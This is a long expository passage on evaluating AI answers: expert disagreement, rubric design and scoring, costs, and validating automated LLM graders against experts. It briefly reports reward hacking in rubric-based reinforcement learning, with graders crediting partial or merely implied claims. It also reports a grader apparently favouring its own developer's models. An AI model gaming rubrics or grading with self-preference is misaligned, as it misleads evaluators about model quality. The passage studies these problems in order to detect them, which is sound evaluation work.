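Combined grades make better reference grades than single ones, but they also raise the measured agreement of any grader compared with them. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Their weighted kappa with each other ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across three qualities, while two language models had values of 0.63 to 0.72 against the experts' average. On the quality where the experts agreed least, the models' higher values don't show that they were better judges, because an average of two grades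 contains less noise than either grade alone. With the Vq and Ve used above, two equally good experts would have a correlation of 0.67 with each other, but a third equally good expert would have a correlation of 0.73 with their average.

Discussing grades can uncover simple mistakes. For *MiraMind* (2025), two evaluators independently judged 100 examples of a model's reasoning about mental health. They agreed on 83% to 92% of judgements, depending on which quality they were judging, and settled the rest through discussion. Experts need to record their separate grades before they talk, because otherwise they will seem to agree even if one has just deferred to the other.

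In adjudication, another expert, usually a senior one, reads the answer and both graders' reasons, then decides the grade. This works well when one grader has overlooked something that can be checked, such as a false citation or a broken step in a proof, but less well on matters of opinion, where the result depends on who adjudicates. In either case, the evaluator should keep the original grades so that readers can see how many verdicts depended on adjudication.

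### Carelessness and real disagreement

Two experts may give different grades because one was tired, or because they hold different standards. Having the same expert grade an answer again some weeks later helps to separate these causes. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) describes an FBI study in which 72 fingerprint examiners reassessed 25 items each. They repeated about 90% of their decisions that two prints did or didn't match, but only 68% of their decisions that the evidence was inconclusive. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement between physicians came from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

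*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that experts apply different standards. After a 90-minute session to align their scoring, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented mental health prompts on eight five-point scales. The study measured their consistency with the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of variance in ratings that comes from real differences between answers. Values below 0.40 count as poor, and a single psychiatrist's ratings scored between 0.087 and 0.295. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556.

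The lowest value was for boundaries and ethical disclaimers. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this scale, and another's average was 1.69 points higher. Of the 170 answers that the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2. Carelessness would not produce such a regular pattern. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a good score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

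Adding graders can't settle this disagreement. A larger panel would give a more precise average, but that average would still depend on how many psychiatrists of each persuasion the evaluator happened to recruit. Jafari and colleagues are also sceptical of adjudication, because it would require one psychiatrist to give up a defensible position, and they warn that longer training might produce conformity instead of agreement. They suggest asking experts to state their approach before grading, then reporting the scores separately for each approach.

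Their evidence is stronger for their claim about disclaimers than for their wider claim that each psychiatrist applied a coherent philosophy. They take the stricter psychiatrist's high scores on the two harm scales to mean that this psychiatrist found the answers dangerous as well as inadequate. But they also describe 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean that the high scores rated the answers as fairly safe. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

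Some of the disagreement may come from the scale itself. A single score for boundaries combines at least two questions: whether the answer states that it comes from an AI, and whether it directs the user to professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both if they answered them separately. They might still disagree about how many points each deserves, but the evaluator could set and publish the points once instead of leaving each psychiatrist to decide.

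## Having experts write rubrics once

Experts who write a rubric settle such points once per question, before anyone grades an answer. Evaluators can then reuse the same rubrics for every later model. In the example, grading a sixth model by hand would take another 5,000 hours, but grading it with the existing rubrics would require no new ones. Evaluators usually have a language model compare each answer with its rubric. Even if the model did this perfectly, its grades would reflect only what the rubric rewards.

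### Building a rubric

Suppose a question asks what a doctor should do about a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and has just been prescribed the antibiotic co-trimoxazole. An AI model answers that co-trimoxazole strengthens the effect of warfarin, that the doctor should test the patient's clotting in three days, and that the patient should stop taking warfarin on her own if she feels unwell. A rubric invented for this example would score the answer as follows.

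| Criterion | Points | Met? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that co-trimoxazole strengthens the effect of warfarin | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Recommends either an antibiotic that interacts less with warfarin or a clotting test within a week | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Lists at least two signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 3 | No | 0 |
| Explains that co-trimoxazole slows the breakdown of warfarin | 2 | No | 0 |
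| Tells the patient to stop warfarin without asking a doctor | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The usual formula is

score = points earned, including penalties ÷ sum of the positive points

so this answer gets 3 ÷ 14, or 21%. Without the advice to stop the warfarin, it would get 64%.

Experts often write a full answer first and then break it into criteria. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a Chinese legal test with 12,337 criteria. Each criterion had to be legally correct, relevant to the question, limited to one requirement, answerable with yes or no, and possible to judge from the answer alone. Together, the criteria for a question had to cover the essentials without overlapping. Before writing the criteria, the experts agreed on standards for situations that recur across questions, such as missing facts or urgent legal deadlines.

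A language model can write the first draft of a rubric. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a model drafted criteria from an expert's reference answer, an expert rewrote them, and a second expert reviewed the result. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a senior auditor wrote example rubrics, a model used them to draft rubrics for the other tasks, and accountants tried the drafts on several models' work and then revised them.

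In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did not use models to draft rubrics because people who review a draft may stay too close to it. When they had a model rewrite finished criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, agreement between automated and human graders fell by 15 to 22 points on a 100-point scale. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by one to four points. The experiment didn't test model-written first drafts that an expert then rewrites, but it is a good reason not to let a model make the final edits.

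Experts who review rubrics written by others find a lot to change. In *OfficeTown* (2026), experts reviewed 32,274 criteria for office tasks and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, or about one for every eight criteria. Experts also disagree with some criteria in finished rubrics. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria in *PRBench*, which implies that they rejected almost 1,200.

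The points given to each criterion are harder to check than its wording. Sharma and colleagues used weights from −5 to 5 and reserved 4 and 5 for requirements without which an answer fails. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined expert-written rubrics from GDPval and a programming test. Of the 48 they could score, ten tended to give more points to less essential criteria. However, the "expert panel" that decided what was essential was a language model playing five characters, so the ten cases are disagreements between the experts who wrote the rubrics and a model, not proven mistakes.

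They also found that, on average, an answer could fail one requirement the panel considered essential and still keep up to 95% of the points. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting separately whether each answer met every essential requirement.

The next step is to test the rubric on real answers. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians picked the best and worst of three to five AI-written patient notes before writing a rubric. A language model then used the rubric to score each of the two notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

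Chen and colleagues scored answers from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family, and flagged any question on which the scores clearly contradicted the order of model size or barely differed. Experts approved repairs to the flawed rubrics, and the researchers dropped questions that still didn't separate the models, which left 649 of the 872 questions. A trial like this may remove questions on which the smaller model really did better, so the final test may exaggerate the advantage of large models. Shah and colleagues' method avoids this risk because an expert judges the actual notes.

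Rubric revision continues after grading starts. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute in which models write step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. One task was to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread through pollen. Experts downgraded more than 70% of a sample of answers that the automated grader had rated feasible, often because the answers described a generic vector (the DNA that carries the gene into the plant) when the rubric required a named one.

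The experts therefore had to decide whether the name mattered. If it didn't, they could delete the requirement. Otherwise, they could add that a generic vector was wrong. Pencharz and colleagues say such problems are hard to foresee and tend to appear as newer models give more detailed answers. Nagl recommends fixing a numbered version of the rubric before grading. After a revision, the evaluator has to regrade earlier models' answers with the new version, or the scores won't be comparable.

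### From criteria to scores

For HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical HealthBench conversation has 11 criteria. Desirable content earns points, undesirable content loses them, and the total is scaled as in the warfarin example. There is no minimum, so an answer can make up for a serious omission by meeting several minor criteria.

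Borgohain and Mariathas explain that the physician disagreement described in the last section concerned only 34 HealthBench criteria, all of which apply to many conversations. Physicians may disagree more or less often about the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

Zheng and colleagues' own test has 2,500 Chinese clinical cases with exactly 30 criteria each, because most cases in a pilot needed between 28 and 32. All criteria count equally. An answer that meets fewer than ten scores zero, and for the rest

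score = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21

An answer that meets 10 criteria therefore scores 5%, and one that meets 20 scores 52%. The threshold is meant to stop answers from earning much credit for scattered points. The 11 models in the study met 60% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 39% of those on the case's medical content.

They chose ten because physicians who answered 285 of the cases met an average of 10.2 criteria. But the median was nine, so at least half of the physicians' answers would score zero. The physicians met 34% of the criteria, while the models met 40% to 52% on the full set, even with a stricter grader. Models probably do better because they write at length and mention more of the 30 points, while physicians may leave out whatever seems unimportant. So a low score on such a rubric is weak evidence that an answer is clinically inadequate.

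*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives each research question in physics, chemistry or biology a ten-point rubric. At least two other experts reviewed every question. An answer succeeds if it earns at least seven points, which the paper treats as equivalent to a good solution. A pass mark makes results easy to explain but hides differences on either side of it. It can also exaggerate small differences, since a model that always earned six points would have a success rate of 0%, and one that always earned seven would have 100%.

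The rubrics in *Long-Form Tasks* score answers from 0 to 10. To reach a score, an answer must meet every requirement for that score and all lower ones. An answer that scores 5 or more counts as feasible. This method suits laboratory work, where one missing step can ruin everything after it. But two answers that lack the same early step both get 2, even if one would otherwise have reached 8 and the other 3. Pencharz and colleagues therefore also give partial credit for each requirement an answer meets.

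A rubric is possible even when nobody knows the answer. For each unsolved question in OpenBioRQ, Jeong had a language model write five to eight criteria and froze them. The criteria cover facts to mention, uncertainties to acknowledge, claims to support with evidence and mistakes to avoid. One question is whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system can slow Alzheimer's disease. An answer must acknowledge that no such treatment has entered a trial for the disease and must not call any of them proven. Each criterion has a weight w from 1 to 3 and a verdict v of 1, 0.5 or 0, and the score is the sum of w × v divided by the sum of w. OpenBioRQ counts a score of at least 0.5 as solving the question, although the question remains open.

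Frozen checklists raised the correlation between two automated graders from 0.35 to 0.82. This shows that the graders were applying the same standard, but no expert wrote the criteria, so the standard may still be wrong. The model that drafted the criteria could also consult model-written reference answers, in which about 74% of the citations didn't support their claims. A smaller flaw is that avoiding a mistake earns points, so even a blank answer gets some credit. Subtracting points for mistakes, as HealthBench does, prevents this.

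### What a rubric costs

Shah and colleagues give unusually detailed cost figures from their study of Hyperscribe, a program that turns recordings of medical visits into updates to patients' records. The study used 823 cases. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, each rubric cost about $29.50. A language model wrote one rubric per case for about $0.02 each.

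The average time and cost per rubric depend on which rubrics are included. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, and a little over half passed the trial. The researchers then used 1,646 of them, two per case. Averaged over only the rubrics used, each took about 34 minutes and cost $56. The rubrics were short, with a median of five criteria.

Even so, the rubrics saved a lot of time. The researchers tested seven versions of Hyperscribe and collected ten notes per case from each, 57,610 in total. The clinicians' 919 hours come to less than a minute per note, whereas physicians in an earlier example needed about ten minutes to rate one summary of patient notes.

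To compare the two kinds of rubric, Shah and colleagues ranked the ten notes for each case by their scores under each rubric. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Hyperscribe versions | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and a model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
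| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means two rubrics put 71% of pairs of notes in the same order. For the last three versions, a model's rubric agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did.

This is weaker evidence for model-written rubrics than it seems. The later notes were better, with median scores of about 95% instead of 84%, so there was less difference between them to rank. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this effect but also attribute the higher agreement to improved rubrics from the model. But the model wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics apparently didn't change between versions, and the higher agreement must have come from the notes or the scoring. On the earlier notes, which varied more in quality, clinicians' rubrics agreed better with each other.

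Shah and colleagues also point out that two rubrics can produce the same ranking while rewarding different things. They recommend using model-written rubrics for routine tests and clinicians' rubrics to check them. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the clinicians' work and employs several of the authors.

### The break-even point

Suppose experts need T minutes to write and check the rubric for one question, and m minutes to give one grade. If A answers to the question each need one grade, direct grading takes m × A minutes. With an automated grader applying the rubric, the experts spend only T minutes, so the rubric saves time when

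T < m × A

If each answer needs g expert grades, the right-hand side becomes m × g × A.

In the example, experts can spend up to 15 × 2 × 5 = 150 minutes on each rubric before direct grading becomes cheaper. At 17.7 minutes per rubric, all 10,000 would take 2,950 hours and cost $295,000, about 12% of the time and cost of direct grading. Checking the automated grades against 500 expert grades would add 125 hours, or 45 seconds per question.

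Longer rubrics can cost far more. The next table shows how many models have to take a test before its rubrics pay off, assuming each grade takes 15 minutes or costs $25 and each answer gets two grades.

| Source | Expert work per question | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 17.7 minutes | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | $177, including a reference answer | 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | About 14 to 16 hours, including the case itself | 28 to 32 |
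| Sharma and colleagues | At least 28 hours, including the question itself | 56 |

The last two rows overstate the work needed to write a rubric for questions that already exist, as in the example. Zheng and colleagues' hours may also be too high. They put construction costs at about 1.6 million yuan, which would mean physicians earned only 40 to 46 yuan (roughly $6) an hour. Chen and colleagues' figure may be too low, because their experts may have charged less than $100 an hour and so worked more hours than the price implies. A pilot of 20 or 30 rubrics would give a better estimate than any of these.

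Rubrics also combine well with sampling, so an evaluator who needs only average scores has no reason to write them for all 10,000 questions. If all five models answer the same sample of 370 questions, writing the rubrics at 17.7 minutes each takes about 110 hours, while having experts grade each answer once takes about 460. Reusing the rubrics saves another 92 hours for each later model, until they need revising.

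The saving disappears if experts apply the rubrics themselves, because a list of criteria usually slows them down. A rubric may still be worth writing for consistency.

### How rubrics fail and how to repair them

**Correct answers that the rubric's author didn't foresee.** Pencharz and colleagues warn that an answer using a valid method missing from the rubric gets a low score, and that listing every possible method takes experts a long time. Working from a single reference answer makes this problem worse. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a system that writes rubrics automatically, tried having a model compare answers with an expert's and turn the flaws into new criteria. The new criteria often required incidental choices the expert had made. Experts can make the same mistake. One of the physics rubrics in *FrontierScience* gives a point for the imaginary part of the dielectric constant,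 which the question doesn't ask for.

A rubric works better if it describes what an answer must achieve instead of how. The warfarin rubric, for example, accepts either a different antibiotic or a clotting test. Where solutions differ more, Nagl recommends writing a separate set of criteria for each accepted approach and judging later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision. *LifeSearch* (2026) makes criteria tied to specific examples optional unless the question requires those examples.

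*SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software design, deducts points only when an answer contradicts a criterion. It neither rewards nor penalizes ideas that match no criterion, so an original idea earns no credit even if it is valid. An expert should therefore read some low-scoring answers from strong models, add any valid approaches the rubric missed, and have all the answers regraded.

A loosely worded criterion can give credit to an answer that mentions a point without understanding it. If the first warfarin criterion only required an answer to mention an interaction, an answer could earn five points for wrongly claiming that co-trimoxazole weakens warfarin. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns against rubrics made up only of "the response mentions" items. Automated graders can make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement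 Learning* (2026) documents graders that gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or only implied a claim it was required to state.

Each criterion should therefore state the correct claim, including its direction, and require the answer to apply it to the facts of the case. Penalizing the opposite claim also helps. Experts can test the criteria by writing an answer that uses all the right terms but explains nothing; if it scores well, the criteria are too shallow.

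Asking a language model to proofread the rubric is less reliable. Aich and colleagues gave a model 480 rubrics with a planted flaw and 60 without one. The model gave the right diagnosis 57% of the time and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound.

**Overlapping criteria.** Suppose the warfarin rubric also gave five points for saying that the two drugs are dangerous together. A single sentence could then earn or lose ten points. Splitting criteria into single requirements makes them easier to judge but makes double counting more likely. Merging them again doesn't always help, because graders may then give full credit to an answer that meets only half of the combined requirement.

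If two criteria receive the same verdict on nearly every answer in a trial, experts should check whether both criteria reward the same thing. If so, the experts can delete one or split the original points between the two.

Rubrics can go out of date, because a new trial or court ruling can make a correct criterion wrong. Many of Zheng and colleagues' criteria name particular drugs, doses or guidelines, all of which may change. Jeong's criterion that no treatment of a certain type has entered an Alzheimer's trial will be false as soon as one does. Jeong recommends checking regularly whether the questions are still open.

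The criteria in *LifeSearch* specify units, time periods and tolerances. For example, a criterion about a drug's price in June 2026 stays correct after the price changes, provided the question asks about the same month. For advice that must be current, each criterion should include its source and the date an expert last checked it. When a guideline changes, the evaluator can then find the affected criteria without rereading all of them. If 5% of the example's rubrics needed ten minutes of revision each year, revision would take about 83 hours a year.

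A rubric can also become too easy. For the last three versions of Hyperscribe, at least a quarter of the notes scored 100%, so the scores no longer showed any difference between those notes. Experts can add harder criteria, but only if they can identify differences that matter. One reviewer in Shah and colleagues' study said that looking for such differences meant finding "a distinction without meaningful difference".

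## Automated graders and how they are checked against experts

A rubric saves experts' time only if a language model can apply it roughly as they would. To check this, evaluators have experts grade a sample of the answers and measure how far the automated grades differ from theirs. On some tests, the automated grades have matched an expert's as closely as a second expert's did. The strength of this evidence depends on which answers the experts graded and how good the models that wrote them were.

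### What the grader receives and returns

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, used a typical set-up to grade answers to 615 questions from business-school cases. Their grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the question, the answer, a rubric, the instructor's solution and a summary of the case. They prompted it to reason through the rubric, award 0 or 1 point for each criterion, and put the total between angle brackets so that a program could find it. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero so that the same answer would get nearly the same grade each time.

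*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026), a project that trains medical language models on openly published data, used pairwise comparison. Its grader received a patient case and two answers, and returned "model 1", "model 2" or "equal". Language models can favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers showed the grader each pair in both orders and counted a tie whenever its choice changed with the order.

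The automated grader for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, also has to open spreadsheets, slides and other files. Patwardhan and colleagues mark 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable because the grader has no internet access, runs only Python code and handles non-speech audio poorly. Missing fonts can also change how a document looks to the grader.

### Measuring the error

Experts first grade a random sample of answers without seeing the automated grades. The evaluator can use some of the expert grades to improve the automated grader's instructions but should hold back the rest for the final test. A grader tuned on a set of answers will look more accurate on those answers than on new ones.

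*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tests models' advice on digital privacy, safety and security. Experts scored one answer to each of 450 questions. The team compared the automated grader's verdicts with their own on random subsets of the questions and reworded its instructions until the correlation stopped improving, at 0.85. If that figure comes from the same answers used to revise the instructions, it is probably somewhat too high. Tuning on 200 answers and reporting the correlation for the other 250 would avoid this.

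A common measure for scores on a scale is the normalised error:

normalised error = average of |automated grade − expert grade| ÷ (highest possible grade − lowest possible grade)

On a scale from 1 to 6, an error of 0.12 means the two grades differ by 0.6 points on average. The measure ignores direction, so a lenient grader and an erratic one can have the same error. Correlation doesn't reflect consistent leniency, so a grader that scored every answer ten points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change how the scores vary together.

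For criteria that a grader marks as met or not met, evaluators often use *macro-F1*. They first calculate an F1 score for each of the two verdicts:

F1 = 2 × times both gave the verdict ÷ (times the grader gave it + times the expert gave it)

Macro-F1 is the average of a grader's F1 scores for the "met" and "not met" labels. In HealthBench, physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marks everything as met would agree with them 77% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" but 0 for "not met", which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

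These figures mean little until the evaluator knows how much experts differ from one another on the same answers. If two experts typically differ by 12 points out of 100, a grader that differs from each of them by 12 agrees with them as closely as they agree with each other. A grader measured against an average of several experts has an easier target than an expert measured against one colleague, so a fair comparison uses the same kind of target for both.

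### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test that measures the automated grader and the human against the same target. The test also determines how much agreement is enough to replace a person, which agreement figures alone do not show. It works as follows with three experts, A, B and C.

1. The three experts and the automated grader all grade the same 50 to 100 answers.
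2. Leave out expert A. For each answer, measure how closely A's grade matches those of B and C, and how closely the automated grade matches them.
3. Find the share of answers on which the automated grader matches B and C at least as well as A does. Then find the share on which A matches them at least as well as the automated grader does. Ties count towards both shares.
4. Subtract an allowance from A's share, because the automated grader is cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts. Test whether the automated grader's share is significantly higher than what remains.
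5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 leaving out B, then C, and correct for running several tests. The automated grader passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Averaging the automated grader's share in step 3 over the experts gives the *average advantage probability*. It estimates the chance that the automated grade is at least as good as a randomly chosen expert's.

Suppose the automated grader matches B and C at least as well as A does on 80 of 100 answers, and A matches them at least as well as the grader does on 84. A is slightly better, but an allowance of 0.2 means the grader only has to beat 64%, which it does easily. With an allowance of 0.05, the same grader would lose. A pass therefore means that the grader is good enough for its price, not necessarily that it is as accurate as an expert. The test also can't detect mistakes that all the experts share.

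Calderon and colleagues tried six language models and four prompt styles on ten datasets, whose human graders ranged from crowd workers to experts. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. Since a dataset could have up to 24 combinations, some may have passed by luck, so an evaluator who chooses a combination this way should test it again on new answers.

In the example, having three experts grade 100 answers would take 75 hours and cost $7,500. If the questions covered ten fields, each with its own experts, doing this for each field would take 750 hours and cost $75,000, or 3% of the cost of grading everything by hand.

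### RAND's two studies

The research organisation RAND has published two studies of automated graders. In the first, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an automated grader to score 11 models on their biological knowledge and their instructions for common laboratory techniques. The grader matched human experts in preliminary checks, but the researchers called for a more rigorous study of its accuracy.

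*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of setting up a grader on four sets of answers.

| Answers | Source of the reference grades | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 235 argumentative essays by school students | Two or three expert graders | 1 to 6 |
| Answers to 48 long-form biology questions | Three biologists with doctorates | Varies by question |
| 70 records of AI agents attempting a computational biology task | One of three biologists with doctorates | 0 to 6 |
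| 596 AI responses to harmful requests | Three human graders | 0 to 3 |

The five methods were:

- *Single rubric*: one prompt contains the experts' rubric, the question and the answer.
- *Metaprompting*: a model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples.
- *List of items*: the grader checks each item of the rubric in a separate call, and a program adds up the points.
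- *Criteria decomposition*: a model splits a general rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- *DSPy prompt optimisation*: software tries many versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the smallest error.

The last two methods need graded examples to tune on. To reserve the expert grades for the test, Dev and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write answers intended to earn particular scores. They kept an answer only if a second model gave it the intended score.

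Dev and colleagues tried each method with five models, three of them small, cheap versions. They used the list of items only on the two biology sets, and criteria decomposition only on the other two. The next table gives the normalised error for GPT-4.1.

| Method | Essays | Biology questions | Agent records | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
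| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| List of items | – | 0.144 | 0.086 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | – | – | 0.235 |
| DSPy prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

The single rubric had the smallest error on three sets and was within the margin of error of the best method on the essays. Dev and colleagues suggest that the tuned prompts fit the artificial answers too closely and didn't carry over to real ones.

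Some of the elaborate prompts may not have worked properly. With Metaprompting, four of the five models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437 on the harmful requests, and with DSPy, four had an error of exactly 0.188 on the agent records. Different models would be unlikely to have such similar errors if they were judging the answers, so these prompts probably led them to give nearly every answer the same score. The study is therefore good evidence for starting with a plain rubric, but weaker evidence that a well-made elaborate prompt can't help.

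Checking items one at a time did help weaker models. On the biology questions, it reduced the error of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.263 to 0.155 but slightly raised the errors of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Small models may be less able than larger ones to check a long list in a single call.

Dev and colleagues report that the single rubric reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to weak automated graders. These graders were GPT-4.1 nano for the agent records and Prometheus, an older model trained for grading, for the harmful requests. The gains don't measure how the method compares with people.

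Dev and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with nonexpert graders on two sets. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants with at most an introductory college biology course graded the answers to the biology questions. In the most cautious analysis, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the nonexperts' on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology questions. The biology difference could easily be due to chance. The essay result is also uncertain, because by the study's calculation a test of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 3.5 points or more.

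The study used the expert grades as the reference, so it had no other expert to compare with GPT-4.1 as a grader. It suggests that an automated grader can replace untrained people, but it does not show whether one could replace a second biologist. All five models are also old by late 2026, and Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Automated grading costs much less than human grading. An assistant took about five hours to grade 47 essays, at a cost of $300, while GPT-4.1 graded the same number in 10 seconds for $0.19. At that price, grading the 50,000 answers in the example once would cost about $200. A stronger model and longer answers might raise the cost a hundredfold, to $20,000, which is still less than 1% of the $2.5 million for expert grading. Checking the grader against 500 expert grades costs $12,500, which may well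 be more than the automated grading itself.

### Results from other tests

In GDPval, the automated grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded the 12 tasks that the grader could not grade, so the comparison covers only the kinds of work suited to automated grading.

HealthBench's official grader is GPT-4.1. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) rechecked it before using it on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. On 3,000 examples that physicians had graded, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians (macro-F1 0.707) slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.681). But those physicians applied only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, while most of the 41,180 criteria that Agnoli and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 to judge were specific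 to one question. Their own coders lacked the clinical training to check those verdicts.

A newer grader, Google's Gemma-4-31B, also agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with each other, at 0.698 against 0.672. Yet Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that it gave one of OpenAI's models a HealthBench score 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported. Slight leniency on each criterion barely affects agreement, but it can shift the overall score when most of the errors are in the same direction. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, even if both graders passed the same check.

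In the business-case study, three people with experience grading such cases each wrote their own rubric and graded ten answers before seeing any automated grades. The automated scores had a correlation of 0.54 with theirs, but with only ten answers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.9. The automated scores were 6.4 points higher on average. About 40% of them fell within ten points of a human's score, while two humans' scores were that close 46.7% of the time.

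| Source | Task | Automated grader against humans | Humans against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Compare a model's work with a professional's | 65.7% agreement | 70.8% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Mark medical criteria as met or not | Macro-F1 of 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | Compare two medical answers | Kappa of 0.56 | Complete agreement, by selection |
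| Meiklejohn and colleagues | Score security advice | Correlation of 0.96 on facts, 0.78 on delivery | Not measured |
| Patel and colleagues | Score business-case answers | Correlation of 0.54; 40% within ten points | 46.7% within ten points |

The numbers in the third column are not a sound basis for ranking these graders. GDPval's 65.7% includes agreement by chance, which the kappa of 0.56 corrects for, and correlations are higher when the answers vary more in quality.

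The two studies also differ in their reference grades. In HelpBench, the experts and the automated grader used the same rubrics, which the experts had written, so the 0.96 shows that the grader applied the factual criteria much as the experts did. In the business-case study, the humans and the automated grader used different rubrics, so the 0.54 reflects disagreement about what to reward as well as about whether an answer achieved it. To learn whether the whole process gives the grade an expert would give, an evaluator needs the second kind of test, even though its result will look worse.

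Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues included only the 576 pairs of answers on which at least two clinicians had all agreed. This makes the reference more trustworthy but removes the hard cases. On safety, where clinicians often disagreed, the grader's kappa with them was only 0.31, the same as the clinicians' kappa with each other.

### Does the rubric matter more than the model?

Lin (August 2026) argued in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* that cheap models can grade open-ended exam answers as reliably as expensive ones if they have a good rubric. Lin took 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and had two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answer them at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six combinations of model and effort then graded all the answers three times.

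Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between graders for 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised the average score of Luna's answers by up to 0.143 of full marks, but when models used more effort to grade, the average grade they gave changed by at most 0.006. Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same grades as the cheap ones.

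Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. When the graders had the official answer but not the detailed criteria, they agreed as well as before, with an intraclass correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.88. When Lin removed the official answer as well, the correlation fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The "rubric" in Lin's title is therefore mostly an answer key. Many questions that need expert graders have several acceptable answers or no known one.

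No human graded any of these answers. Lin checked the ends of the scale by adding blank answers, which always got zero, and the official answers, which got 99% of full marks on average. For answers between those extremes, the study measures only whether the models agree with each other. If they all accept the same plausible but false legal citation, they will agree and all be wrong. The agreement Jeong obtained between automated graders using frozen checklists has the same limitation.

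In RAND's comparison with experts, all five models graded the biology answers with the same single rubric, but their errors ranged from 0.120 for GPT-4.1 to 0.263 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The choice of model therefore mattered a great deal. Lin's cheapest grader is much newer than any of these models, which may explain why the two studies differ. Once a model is good enough to apply a rubric, a stronger one may add little, but neither study shows how good a model must be to grade long expert answers.

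The automated graders scored the six sets of exam essays within 0.04 of each other, whether they had a rubric with 26 levels or no guidance at all. As Lin acknowledges, the essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to tell them apart, and only human graders could settle which.

### Biases to test for

Language models sometimes favour their own writing or that of related models. GDPval's grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models. Strong work is harder to grade in general, but for other companies' models the grader's agreement with experts was closer to the experts' agreement with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues link this pattern to earlier evidence of self-preference.

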